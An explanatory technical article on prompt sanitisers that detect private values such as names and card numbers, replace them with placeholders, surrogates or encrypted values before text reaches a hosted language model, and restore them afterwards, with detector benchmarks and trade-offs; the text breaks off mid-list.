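# Replacing private values in prompts before they reach a hosted language model: methods, restoration and the cost to answers

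## What a prompt sanitiser does and whom it protects against

A prompt sanitiser is software that hides private values in a prompt before it reaches a hosted language model, which an outside provider runs. The sanitiser runs on the user's own machine or inside the user's organisation. It finds private values such as names, account numbers and salaries, replaces each with a stand-in, sends the altered text to the model, and puts the originals back into the answer. When this works, the user reads a reply containing the original values, and the provider never receives them. It often doesn't work perfectly, so it matters how much private text still reaches the provider and how much worse the answers become.

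### What the provider receives

A cloud model works on readable text, so the provider receives the full prompt. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) covers prompts and uploaded files, images and audio, as well as the account holder's name, contact details, payment information, IP address and device details. The company may train its models on what users type unless they opt out. It removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it has a reason to keep them longer because of the law, security or suspected fraud. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) also allows it to use personal data to tailor advertisements for people on its Free and Go plans. Business customers who use the API have separate contracts, and neither policy applies to what they send.

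A sanitiser changes only the text of the prompt. Removing a user's name therefore achieves little if the provider already has it from their credit card payments. Sanitising helps more with information the provider does not already hold, such as a salary or a diagnosis, and with information about patients, clients and colleagues who are mentioned in a prompt but have not opened an account themselves.

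Designers of sanitisers usually assume a provider that is "honest but curious". In *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026), such a provider runs the model correctly and returns its true answer, but may inspect, log, keep and analyse whatever passes through, and may link one session to another or to outside information. It knows how the sanitiser works but has no access to the user's device, which holds the secret keys and the map, a private table that links each stand-in to its original. This threat model does not cover a provider that tampers with answers or malware on the user's laptop. The sanitiser also protects only the values it detects, and a provider may still guess a hidden value from the words around it.

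"Curious" is a slightly misleading word for the provider, because data can leak without anyone at the company wanting to read it. Edemacu and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering*, count an intruder who gets past the provider's interface as a second adversary, and cite a flaw in the Redis client, a software library, that caused ChatGPT to leak users' chat history. *Position* (2025), a taxonomy of privacy incidents around language models, has a category for chats that escape through a compromised provider or uninformed consent, and lists legal proceedings among the places they end up. If a sanitiser replaces a name before the prompt is sent, the name never enters the provider's log and cannot leak from it in any of these ways.

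The main threat to private values in a prompt comes from whoever hosts the model, and methods that protect training data do nothing about it. Those methods address the better-known risk that a model will memorise its training data and reveal it to strangers. In that case, as *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) observes, any user of the model could be the attacker.

Cryptography offers stronger protection in principle, because the provider can compute on a prompt that stays encrypted. But the best methods that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues cite needed over 16 minutes for a single pass through BERT, a small language model from 2018. The provider would also have to build its service around these methods, whereas a sanitiser works with any provider that accepts text.

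### How often prompts contain private values

How much private information prompts contain depends heavily on what counts as private. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses complete ChatGPT histories collected in February 2026 from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. An open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B, classified all 1.24 million user messages and flagged 34.5% as containing personal information. Most of that information is not the kind a sanitiser removes. Job and education made up 25.1% of the flagged messages, lifestyle and habits 18.7%, and mood and mental state 11.6%. Personal identifiers made up only 2.0% (roughly 0.7% of all messages), account credentials 1.9% (0.6%), and wealth or salary 5.9% (2%).

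Those small figures are probably underestimates. The category shares add up to exactly 100%, so each message seems to have only one label, and a job application with a phone number at the top would most likely count only under "job". People willing to hand over their whole chat history for a fee may also have been either less careful or more careful than the average user.

Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, found a much higher figure in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations whose users had free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. They ran a commercial detector from Microsoft's Azure service over a sample and found personally identifiable information in more than 70% of queries, even though WildChat's curators had already tried once to remove it. But the detector's count includes organisations and people in stories, who may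 be fictional. None of the strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were bank account numbers, though most were access tokens for online services, which are also sensitive.

The detector flagged 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. In both tasks, people paste in an existing document, along with any names and addresses it contains.

Prompts often contain somebody's name but rarely give away a bank login. A sanitiser has to handle all the prompts with names, because it usually can't distinguish a neighbour called Agnieszka from a character in a novel.

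### The four steps, with an example

Suppose Maria Keller, who earns 62,000 euros a year, wants a letter to Northfield Clinic disputing a 1,480-euro bill, and wants to know what share of her monthly pay the bill is. Her sanitiser detects four private values, replaces them, sends the resulting prompt to the model, and restores the original values in the reply. The table shows the text at each step, with an invented reply of the kind a capable model might give.

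| Stage | Text | Does the provider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | I am Maria Keller and I earn 62,000 euros a year. Write a letter to Northfield Clinic disputing its bill of 1,480 euros, and tell me what share of my monthly pay the bill is. | No |
| Sanitised prompt | I am [PERSON_1] and I earn [AMOUNT_1] a year. Write a letter to [ORG_1] disputing its bill of [AMOUNT_2], and tell me what share of my monthly pay the bill is. | Yes |
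| Map | [PERSON_1] = Maria Keller; [AMOUNT_1] = 62,000 euros; [ORG_1] = Northfield Clinic; [AMOUNT_2] = 1,480 euros | No |
| Reply | Dear [ORG_1], I dispute your bill of [AMOUNT_2] and ask for an itemised statement. Yours faithfully, [PERSON_1]. The share is [AMOUNT_2] divided by one twelfth of [AMOUNT_1]. | Yes |
| Restored reply | Dear Northfield Clinic, I dispute your bill of 1,480 euros and ask for an itemised statement. Yours faithfully, Maria Keller. The share is 1,480 euros divided by one twelfth of 62,000 euros. | No |

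Maria gets back a letter that is ready to post, but instead of the percentage she gets a correct formula and has to do the calculation herself. Dividing 62,000 by 12 gives 5,166.67, and 1,480 is 28.6% of that. If the sanitiser had left the two amounts in the prompt, the cloud model could have returned "28.6%", but the provider would have learned what an unnamed person earns.

Her prompt asks for a letter and a percentage. The letter uses the names only as labels, so any label will work if the model returns it unchanged. Calculating the percentage requires the actual numbers. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues based their system on this distinction between values where the answer depends only on their format and values where it depends on their quantity.

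The stand-ins in the table are placeholders, labels that anyone can recognise as substitutes. A sanitiser can also use surrogates, which are realistic false values of the same kind, such as another woman's name or another clinic. Plain redaction deletes a value or covers it with the same mark used for every value, so the cloud model has no way to refer to it and there is nothing to restore.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also define the procedure formally. Here *p* is the prompt, *f* is the cloud model and *K* is a secret that stays with the user.

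1. An annotator *M* marks each sensitive piece of *p* with its type, giving *M*(*p*).
2. A sanitising algorithm *E* produces the text to send, *p′* = *E*(*K*, *M*(*p*)).
3. The cloud model answers it: *r′* = *f*(*p′*).
4. A restoring algorithm *D* returns *r* = *D*(*K*, *r′*).

In Maria's case, the map serves as *K*. The types in the first step depend on context. For example, 53 is an age in "My age is 53 years" but part of an address in "I stay at 53 Broadway Street", and a sanitiser that confuses the two will pick the wrong kind of replacement.

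### What the studies measure

An identifier, such as a name, phone number or card number, points to a person or an account by itself. A quasi-identifier does so only in combination with other details. For example, a small town may have just one 61-year-old nurse, even though the job, age or town alone would not identify anyone.

Recall is the share of the private values present that the detector finds. Leakage is the share of annotated private values (those that people or a reference tool have marked in the test data) that still reach the cloud model. If Maria's sanitiser missed "Northfield Clinic" but found and replaced her other three private values, its recall would be 75% and its leakage 25%. Kan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting User Privacy in Remote Conversational Systems*, report the complement of leakage, a "privacy removal rate" equal to one minus the fraction of private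 items that remain. Elmahallawy and colleagues report both the share of values that leak and the share of prompts from which nothing leaks. Maria's clinic is only a quarter of her private values, but missing it means her whole prompt counts as leaking, so the same sanitiser can look rather good on the first measure and rather bad on the second. Both measures count a clinic's name the same as a credit card number.

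Utility cost is the loss in accuracy or quality of the final answer compared with sending the original prompt. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define it through a quality score *Q*. Let α be the expected value of *Q*(*p*, *f*(*p*)), the score of the ordinary answer, and β the expected value of *Q*(*p*, *D*(*K*, *f*(*p′*))), the score of the answer that has gone through the sanitiser. The utility cost is the distance between α and β. They define it for each prompt because the loss depends on what the user asks. Removing the user's age, 46, should not worsen an answer about the average age in New York, but it might make medical advice much worse.

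When the answer is a percentage, *Q* can be a check of whether it is right. A letter has no single right answer, so many experiments use an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two.

### Where the method came from

Hospitals faced this problem decades before chatbots existed, because researchers wanted to read patient records without learning who the patients were. Sweeney (1996), in *Replacing Personally-Identifying Information in Medical Records, the Scrub System*, worked with 275 patient records containing 3,198 letters to doctors. Searching the letters for names and numbers already in the patient's file found only 30 to 60% of the identifying information, since relatives, nicknames and other doctors were not in the file. Sweeney's program ran many small detectors in competition, such as one for first names and one for dates, and found 99 to 100%. It gave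 the same name the same replacement every time, which most sanitisers still do. Sweeney also noted that a patient who fell ill "while acting as the U.S. Ambassador to England" can be identified without a name. US health privacy law later listed 18 kinds of identifier to remove, and the i2b2 research programme ran open competitions on the task in 2006, 2014 and 2016, according to *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records*. Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, compared 18 systems and found that most still relied on hand-written patterns and dictionaries, though machine learning was becoming more common. They warned that de-identified text is "often far from anonymous". Clinical researchers also developed the use of surrogates, under the name "Hiding in Plain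 Sight", which Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) continue to refine in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*.

All of this work only removed names, because a researcher reading scrubbed records has no need to get them back. Someone who asks a model to write a letter does, and in 2023 several groups added a step to restore them. Kan and colleagues let the user choose which types of value to hide, rewrote the prompt in several rounds, kept the map on the user's side and used it to restore the reply. A few months later, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), from a laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, published *Hide and Seek (HaS)*, a system built from language models small enough for a phone or laptop. One version replaces entities with bare type labels; the other has a local model invent surrogates, so that the FBI becomes the CIA and Washington becomes New York.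 Since the bare labels carry no numbers, two organisations in one prompt look identical and a simple table could not tell them apart. A second local model therefore reads the original prompt, the sanitised one and the reply, and writes out the restored text. (The later systems PAPILLON and PRISM give local models even more to do.) In Chen and colleagues' tests, performance fell by at most 1.2% in sorting news articles by topic and, with the larger restoring model, by 0.9 to 2.3% in translation. They excluded looking up facts and continuing a text, where the cloud model has to know what the hidden words mean. Their privacy test is harder to interpret, because it measures how closely an attacker's reconstruction resembles the whole original text, most of which the sanitiser never touched. Elmahallawy and colleagues have since counted leaked values directly. On 664 prompts from PUPA, a benchmark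 of real WildChat queries that contain personal information, Hide and Seek let 19.8% of the private values through while keeping 86% of the request. On a separate set of 1,000 test documents it leaked only 5.2% overall, but that included 8 of the 33 social security numbers.

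## Finding the private values in a prompt

If the detector misses a name, the name goes to the provider exactly as the user typed it, however good the later steps are. The detector that Elmahallawy and colleagues used missed 2.1% of the private values in their test data.

Detectors also flag harmless text. Precision is the share of flagged values that are private. Many studies combine precision *P* and recall *R* in one score, F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high.

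### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detectors use regular expressions, which are rules that match strings with a particular shape. An email address has an @ sign followed by a domain, and a British National Insurance number has two letters, six digits and a final letter. These rules need no training and run almost instantly. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which tests detectors for Russian and English, they reached an F1 of 100% on email addresses, 95.5% on bank cards and 88% on Russian taxpayer numbers.

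Many harmless strings have the same shape as private ones. A 16-digit parcel number looks just like a card number. Real card numbers, however, satisfy a rule called the Luhn check, which most accidental matches fail. For the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, it goes like this:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. The 4 becomes 8, and seven of the 1s become 2s.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9. Here there are none.
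3. Add everything up, including the eight digits that stayed the same: 8 + 14 + 8 = 30.
4. Accept the number if the total is a multiple of 10, as 30 is.

The number 1234-5678-9012-3456 has a Luhn sum of 64, which is not a multiple of 10, so it fails. One random number in ten passes by chance, so the check removes about 90% of accidental matches. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) uses this check and a similar weighted sum for US bank routing numbers. Driving licence numbers have no such checksum, so its pattern accepts one only if a phrase like "driver's license" appears within 60 characters.

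Checksums can also reject real private values. If a user mistypes any one digit of a card number, the number fails the Luhn check, and a sanitiser that requires a valid checksum sends the fifteen correct digits to the provider. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, therefore flag anything that the text presents as a card number and leave checksums to a later step.

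Names have no fixed shape, so patterns miss them almost entirely.

### Named-entity recognisers

A named-entity recogniser is a model trained on annotated text to mark the names of people, organisations and places. It uses the surrounding words, so it can find names that were not in its training text. In Jathanna's tests, patterns alone reached an F1 of 65.1%. Adding a recogniser from spaCy, a widely used language-processing library, raised this by 31.5 points, and a second, smaller recogniser brought it to 97.4%. These figures are probably too high, since Jathanna chose the confidence thresholds using the test queries.

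Recognisers do much worse on text unlike their training data. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested a recogniser that labels people, organisations and places. On kinds of text it was not trained on, it scored 0.48 for news but only 0.11 for synthetic medical consultations. Part of the drop is unavoidable because the model has no label for phone numbers or email addresses.

A value's type also depends on the surrounding words. A pattern for two-digit numbers can't distinguish 53 as an age from 53 as a street number. The formal definition from Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assumes an annotator that identifies types correctly, but real detectors often make mistakes.

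### Models that take their labels as input

An ordinary recogniser has a fixed list of labels and must be retrained to add one, such as "patient number". GLiNER, a family of models that several companies have adapted for private data, takes the labels as input along with the text, and scores each stretch of text against each label. A hospital and a bank can therefore use the same model with different lists. The popular versions process the labels again with every prompt, so longer or more detailed lists make them slower.

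Hsu and Berlin compared two such models at a realistic false-positive rate, adjusting each so that, for any one category, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 WildChat conversations. On AI4Privacy, a synthetic dataset in eight languages, NVIDIA's version of GLiNER then found 68.5% of card numbers and 49.4% of social security numbers. It found 99.7% and 97.9% on Nemotron-PII, another synthetic dataset, but NVIDIA had made that dataset and trained the model on part of it. The model also seems to have learned to miss values that the dataset leaves unlabeled. Nemotron-PII does not label IP addresses inside web addresses, and when Hsu and Berlin counted those too, the model's recall on IP addresses fell from 99.5% to 72.1%.

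Hsu and Berlin's own detector, which is smaller than both, found 97.6% of the AI4Privacy card numbers. But it covers only 12 kinds of structured identifier, which don't include names or postal addresses, so a sanitiser would need another way to find those.

Many of the misses in this comparison were values that a model flagged but gave the wrong type. One German sentence contains a request for "6518154446209804" to pay diploma fees. NVIDIA's model labelled it a tax number, and Fastino's GLiNER2 labelled it a phone number. The number fails the Luhn check, so a strict card pattern would also have missed it. A sanitiser that replaces everything flagged would often still have hidden such a value, though with the wrong kind of stand-in. The recall figures therefore overstate how much the GLiNER models would leak in a sanitiser.

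Measured recall also depends heavily on how the test data is labelled. AI4Privacy labels "YV9022888" in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number. Hsu and Berlin relabelled the data and dropped such cases, because nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Their detector's recall on social security numbers is 92.3% under the new labels but 23.7% under the original ones, for the same output. The original labels are arguably better for evaluating a sanitiser, because a passport number is just as private when the sentence around it doesn't say what it is.

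### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free detector small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI built it by converting a small generative language model into a classifier. The classifier reads the words on both sides of each token (a word or piece of a word) and labels all the tokens in one pass. A decoder then picks the most plausible sequence of labels overall, so that a phone number comes out as one value instead of three fragments.

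Privacy Filter's eight categories are private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. None covers organisations, so the filter would leave "Northfield Clinic" in the prompt sent to the provider. Users can tune the decoder towards recall or precision, but new categories require further training.

OpenAI measured how much Privacy Filter relies on being told what a value is. The model found only 31.8% of phone numbers when they appeared without a clue, as in "442 222 47571", compared with 91.9% when a clue such as "This is my home landline number" came first and 57.4% when the clue came afterwards. It found 96.2% of email addresses without a clue, but only 41.4% of street addresses even when a clue came first. Recall also drops as the distance between the clue and the value grows, for example when a user writes that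 "marigold" will stand for their electricity account number and gives the number much later. When digits were spelled out as words, recall was 67.4%.

OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter found 98.0% of private tokens on one large synthetic benchmark. In Uppala's tests on 32 datasets, the model's F1 was 0.86 on AI4Privacy but 0.46 on the medical consultations, where it found 82% of the marked values but only 32% of what it flagged was marked. The 32% understates the model's precision, because the dataset marks only details about the person asking, so anyone else's name counts as a false alarm. Averaged over the datasets with private data, F1 was 0.78 for email addresses and 0.40 for people's names.

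Uppala's advice against using Privacy Filter with non-Latin scripts is probably too pessimistic. Uppala measured an F1 of 0.03 in Ukrainian and 0.04 in Farsi, but the test sentences come from news and encyclopaedic text, where many of the names presumably belong to public figures, whose names the model learned not to flag. Even in English, it scored only 0.40 on these tests. In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic private data, recall was 89% in Russian and 86% in Arabic, a few points below the best languages.

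### General language models as detectors

A general language model can also be prompted to list every private value in a text, which an ordinary program then finds and replaces. Uppala tried this with GPT-4o, which found 94.9% of the values in the medical consultations, against Privacy Filter's 81.8%. GPT-4o did worse on AI4Privacy, with an F1 of 0.54 against 0.86, because the strings it returned often started or ended at slightly different places from the marked ones.

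GPT-4o is a cloud model, so using it to find private values would send an outside provider the text the sanitiser is meant to protect. Uppala includes it only as an upper limit. A local model avoids this problem but is usually weaker, and it has to write out its list of private values token by token, whereas a classifier labels the whole text at once. Large models can still help without seeing users' prompts. Hsu and Berlin had GPT-5 Mini label 1.12 million public examples, then trained their small detector on them.

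### How Presidio combines recognisers

Many sanitisers use several of these detectors together because they miss different values. A common tool for this is Presidio, an open-source framework that Microsoft originally developed. It runs several recognisers over the same text. Some use patterns and checksums, and others use a named-entity model. Microsoft's documentation shows that for each value a recogniser finds, it returns a type, a start and end position, and a confidence score.

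Presidio then looks for context words near each match. In the settings Tessl lists, a context word among the five words before the match raises its score by 0.35, with a minimum resulting score of 0.4. A run of digits might score 0.05 as a bank account number, because many other kinds of values are also runs of digits, but "my account is" in front of it would raise the score to 0.4. Presidio ignores words after the match under these settings, so "442 222 47571 is my home landline number" gets no such boost.

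Finally, Presidio drops every match scoring below a threshold. The default is 0, according to Microsoft's API reference, so even the weakest matches are kept unless the operator raises it. Operators can also log which recogniser and pattern produced a match, and which context words raised its score, which helps them find out why the sanitiser keeps hiding a product code, for example.

Jathanna instead runs detectors one after another, and each stage blanks out what it has found before passing the text on. The order matters because if the pattern for five-digit US postcodes ran before the one for nine-digit bank routing numbers, it could blank out five of the nine digits and leave the other four visible.

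Combining recognisers does not guarantee good results. In Uppala's tests, Presidio with its standard settings scored 0.43 on AI4Privacy and 0.27 on the medical consultations, well below Privacy Filter on both.

### Why a single miss matters

A detector with 99% recall can still miss private values in many documents. If a document contains 26 private values and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of finding all 26 is 0.99 to the power of 26, or 77%, so about 23% of such documents leak at least one value. At 95% recall, 74% do. Keeping leaks to 2% of such documents would require a recall of 99.92%.

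A single missed mention can also expose a value that was replaced everywhere else in the document. If a contract mentions Agnieszka Nowak five times and the sanitiser replaces only four, the provider still learns her name and can probably work out which placeholder stands for her.

### A benchmark on Russian and British documents

Most of the tests above use short texts with only a few private values each. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tests whole documents in Russian and UK English. It covers Presidio, Privacy Filter, GLiNER Guard, the Russian tool pii-guard, and Prompt Anonymizer, an English tool built on Presidio. It also includes a baseline that uses only patterns and Beskorovainyi's own engine, pii-roundtrip, which is built on pii-guard and GLiNER Guard.

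To pass on detection, a tool had to find at least 99% of structured identifiers and 95% of names, addresses and organisations, and could leave a whole value visible in at most 2% of documents. The entire 95% confidence interval for each measure had to meet the threshold.

Beskorovainyi also refused to judge any tool on a dataset released by the tool's own developers. Such a dataset can overstate how well the tool works. GLiNER Guard, for example, found 87.1% of Russian identifiers on its developers' dataset but 70.8% on an outside one. On outside datasets of short texts, the best existing tools came fairly close to the thresholds. In Russian, pii-guard found 97.7% of identifiers and leaked in 0.7% of texts. In UK English, GLiNER Guard found 96.4% and leaked in 4.0%. The English test slightly favoured GLiNER Guard, because its developers had trained it partly on Nemotron-PII, the source of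 the texts.

For the main test on documents, a program generated 1,000 contracts, letters, certificates, personnel documents and hospital discharge summaries in each language. Each Russian document contains about 30 private values, and each English one about 26. Before running any tool on the files, Beskorovainyi published them with the rules and a promise to report the result.

| Tool | Documents with a whole value visible (Russian / UK) | Identifiers found | Names, addresses and organisations found | Masked fragments that touch private data |
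|---|---|---|---|---|
| pii-guard | 60.8% / – | 92.4% / – | 73.4% / – | 87.6% / – |
| GLiNER Guard | 99.6% / 58.3% | 72.9% / 95.4% | 78.4% / 88.9% | 77.0% / 94.8% |
| Presidio | 87.1% / 61.1% | 91.1% / 92.5% | 60.8% / 58.5% | 76.1% / 79.0% |
| Privacy Filter | 97.0% / 81.1% | 95.8% / 95.7% | 74.2% / 84.4% | 81.2% / 92.9% |
| Prompt Anonymizer | – / 100% | – / 68.1% | – / 51.5% | – / 99.0% |
| Patterns only | 100% / 100% | 90.8% / 90.7% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
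| pii-roundtrip | 0.3% / 0.2% | 100% / 100% | 99.93% / 99.98% | 98.4% / 99.8% |

The best existing tools left a whole value visible in 61% of Russian and 58% of UK documents. This count is lenient because it treats an address as leaked only if all of it stays visible. If partial leaks also count, such as a street name left after the postcode is removed, the existing tools fail in 83.5% to 100% of documents. This is how Presidio can miss over 40% of UK names, addresses and organisations and still come close to GLiNER Guard in the first column.

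Documents are more likely than short texts to contain a value that was not fully masked, in large part because they contain more values. The UK documents each contain about 13 identifiers and 13 names, addresses or organisations. If GLiNER Guard missed values independently at the rate its recall implies, about 88% of these documents would contain at least one value that it did not fully mask. The measured figure is 83.5%, so independence is a decent approximation here.

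Noise accounts for much of the rest. About 40% of the documents have typos, double spaces and unusual number formats. pii-guard leaks private values in 41.2% of clean documents and 89.2% of noisy ones. For GLiNER Guard, in English, the rates are 38.3% and 86.0%. Nearly all the noisy documents also contain an identifier in a deliberately hard format: spelled out in words, separated by dots, or with one wrong digit that breaks its checksum. Results for documents with hard formats are therefore almost the same as for noisy documents, and the benchmark can't show the effect of ordinary typos alone.

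Some leaks are of types that the tool was not built to detect. Neither pii-guard nor Privacy Filter has a label for organisations. Excluding organisations lowers the share of documents with leaks to 31.5% for pii-guard on Russian documents, and from 81.1% to 33.0% for Privacy Filter on UK documents. Privacy Filter still leaks in 87.1% of Russian documents. Beskorovainyi counts unsupported types in the main result, which is reasonable because the provider would still see those values.

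GLiNER Guard does support organisation names, but it leaked a person's name in 328 of the UK documents, often because it masked the full name at the top and missed the signature or a short form such as a title and surname. It also leaked a National Health Service number in 142 documents and a card number in 109.

The new engine adds checksum rules, recognises digits written as words, and masks whole addresses, all without a new model. Once it finds a name in a document, it masks every other mention, including Russian forms with different case endings. It met all the detection thresholds in both languages, though it restores Russian names less reliably than English ones.

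These results are much less impressive than they look. Beskorovainyi developed the engine over six earlier sets of documents from the same generator, studying its errors after each one. An early version failed the leak threshold in English, with a leak rate of 3.7%. Beskorovainyi also chose the hard formats and built the engine to handle them. The engine and the generator share checksum code, and Beskorovainyi calls the identifier results "close to circular".

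The engine's advantage seems far smaller on the only English identifiers from outside the generator. Of 553 original identifiers in Nemotron-PII, the engine found 552 and GLiNER Guard found 548. Even the outside datasets are synthetic, like the rest of the study's data, so it is unknown how often the engine would leak private values from a real contract. The finding about existing tools is more reliable because none of them was developed with the generator, but the exact percentages depend on how much noise Beskorovainyi chose to add.

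Masking every later mention of a name should still work on real documents, because it doesn't depend on how the generator writes and it fixes a kind of error that GLiNER Guard made repeatedly.

### Masking too much

The easiest way to raise recall is to mask anything that might be private, but this removes information that the cloud model needs. Jathanna gives the example of someone asking for the tax benefits of Wyoming. If the sanitiser replaces the state with [PLACE_1], the model can't identify which state's tax benefits to describe. Restoration can put the word "Wyoming" back into the answer, but it can't add the missing tax information.

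"Wyoming" is private in "Revanth lives in Wyoming" but not in a general question about the state. Jathanna's system therefore keeps a place name only if it appears solely in clauses that open with a phrase such as "what is" or "tell me about". The rule takes little computation and handles both cases, but it depends on users phrasing their questions fairly predictably.

Dates also cause false alarms. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) attributes 44.5% of Privacy Filter's false alarms to dates, on 100 sample texts supplied with the tool. In the bilingual benchmark, more than a fifth of the fragments that Presidio masked contained no private data. pii-roundtrip was very precise on documents from its own generator but less so on short Russian texts from elsewhere, where it masked ordinary words and slang as personal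 data and about 11% of its masks overlapped with nothing labelled private.

Some operators accept lower recall to avoid this. Equalify, a project at the University of Illinois Chicago, runs Presidio on course materials with the detectors for names, dates and places switched off, because they kept flagging technical terms, company names and job titles. That may be sensible for lecture notes, which contain few private names, but in a sanitiser for letters or medical questions, the same settings would let through most of what users want to hide.

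A private value can be essential to the answer, as a patient's age often is, so better detection alone would not solve the problem. In *PII-Bench*, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can pick out which private values a question depends on. The models found private values adequately, but even advanced ones struggled to judge which were relevant, especially when a prompt described several people.

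## What to put in place of a name or an account number

Once a sanitiser finds a private value, it has to put something in its place. Suppose Maria Keller writes, "I am Maria Keller. Write to Northfield Clinic and ask for a refund to card 4012-8888-8888-1881." The model can write a good letter without her name, the clinic's name or the card number. The table compares four replacements.

| Replacement | What the provider receives | What the model can still use | What the provider learns | What the user's side stores |
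|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform redaction | I am ████. Write to ████ and ask for a refund to card ████. | Only the surrounding words | Where the hidden values are | Nothing, so it can't restore them |
| Typed, numbered placeholders | I am [PERSON_1]. Write to [ORG_1] and ask for a refund to card [CARD_1]. | The kind of each value, and who is who | Where the values are, their types, and which ones repeat | A map |
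| Realistic surrogates | I am Helen Marsh. Write to Eastbrook Clinic and ask for a refund to card 5555-5555-5555-4444. | The same, plus gender and a plausible format | Gender, format and repeats, but perhaps not that anything is hidden | A map |
| Format-preserving encryption | ...ask for a refund to card 2836-7150-2244-1866. (Names need an extra step.) | Length and layout, and which values match | Length, layout and repeats | A key |

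Numbered placeholders such as "[PERSON_1]" are the simplest method that allows restoration. They don't show a person's gender, which matters if the model has to write about that person in the third person or translate into a language with gendered grammar. A surrogate, which is a realistic false name, can show gender, but it is harder to spot if restoration fails. If Maria uses a model to write a letter to her clinic, she is more likely to notice the signature "[PERSON_1]" before she posts it than the signature "Helen Marsh".

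A surrogate also keeps only the features that its designers planned for. One real user asked which degree programmes at several universities would best prepare them for a job at Boeing. Veil-Then-Reveal, built by Elmahallawy and colleagues, replaces every organisation with a name from a list of invented companies, so Columbia University became "Franklin, Hooper and Nunez". The model still recommended a combination of programmes, but it could not use any information about Columbia. Rescriber, which uses numbered placeholders, sent "[AFFILIATION2]" and got much the same advice.

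### Comparisons of labels and surrogates

Labels work better when they show what kind of value they hide. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemPrivacy*, tested this on assistants that store facts about a user in the cloud and look them up in later conversations. Typed labels such as EMAIL_1 did best, untyped labels such as Mask_1 did much worse, and asterisks, which the user's device can't turn back into the original values, did worst. Typed labels kept the loss in performance within 1.6% across several memory systems, though the users and conversations in the main benchmark were synthetic. Types probably matter more for these assistants than in a one-off letter, because an assistant that needs an email address has to find the right label among hundreds.

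Whether the labels are numbered also matters. *DP-MemView* (2026) includes a test in which every protected detail of the same type gets an identical label. An observer could then do no better than chance at telling apart two sets of memories that differed only in those details. But the model could not tell them apart either, so its answers lost most of their personal content.

Jathanna compared surrogates with Presidio's default labels on 1,123 synthetic queries, using BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning from a language model's internal representations. Queries with surrogates scored 94.85% against the originals, and queries with labels scored 81.59%. This is weak evidence about the answers, because Jathanna compared only the queries, and one woman's name will resemble another's more than it resembles "[PERSON]". The two systems also used different detectors. Presidio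 replaced dates of every kind, while Jathanna's system looked for dates of birth, and this difference must account for some of the gap.

Elmahallawy and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. On real prompts, Rescriber's placeholders left the median perplexity unchanged, while Veil-Then-Reveal's surrogates raised it by 20% because the tool picks names regardless of the rest of the sentence.

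Jathanna also had Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, try to recover the hidden values in 100 queries. It recovered 3 of 196 values from the queries with labels (one name and two places) and none from those with surrogates. Jathanna suggests that a label shows an attacker exactly where to guess. That is plausible, but with only three recoveries, all of them would come from the same method a quarter of the time even if the two methods were equally safe.

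### Keeping track of who is who

A value must get the same stand-in throughout a conversation. If Maria became Helen in one paragraph and Ruth in the next, the model would write about two women. Veil-Then-Reveal ignores capitalization and extra spaces when it compares values, so "Marie Curie" and "MARIE CURIE" both become Ágnes Orosz.

Different values must also never share a stand-in. If Maria and her doctor both became Helen Marsh, the model would confuse them, and the sanitiser could not determine which name to restore. SurrogateShield, Jathanna's system, keeps a list of the stand-ins already in use and picks again if it draws one of them. After 50 clashes it adds a random four-character suffix. It allows expressions of gender such as "she/her" to share stand-ins, because there are too few of them to give each original its own.

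Variants of a name are harder, because a sanitiser that only compares strings will treat "Maria Keller", "Ms Keller" and "Maria" as three people. Veil-Then-Reveal has this problem. In one worked example, Marie Curie becomes Ágnes Orosz but plain "Marie" becomes Taru. Pierre Curie becomes Carlo Krogh, so the prompt no longer shows that the couple share a surname.

A sanitiser could instead group the mentions first, choose one false given name and one false surname for each person, and build every variant from those parts. "Ms Keller" would become "Ms Marsh". With placeholders, the map has to record each form separately, or "Dear Ms [PERSON_1]" will come back as "Dear Ms Maria Keller". Grouping can also go wrong, because a later "Keller" may be Maria's brother.

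### Turning one account number into another

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues object to using a map from replacements back to the original values. The map grows with every value, and each user needs a separate one. An organisation that keeps the map after the session is storing private data that the law may require it to delete on request. The researchers' system, Preempt, instead encrypts values that matter only for their format, and needs one short key to decrypt them.

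Ordinary encryption would turn a card number into a string of random bytes. Format-preserving encryption turns it into another number of the same length. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, for example, and the key determines which of them each one becomes. No two turn into the same one, so encrypted numbers of the same format can't collide. Preempt uses this as follows, where *K* is the key, *N* is the set of values with the right format, and *x* is the original value:

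1. When a user registers, Preempt generates *K* and keeps it for all later sessions.
2. A named-entity recogniser marks the private values in a prompt and their types.
3. Preempt replaces each value with *y* = *E*(*K*, *N*, *x*), where *E* is the encryption function.
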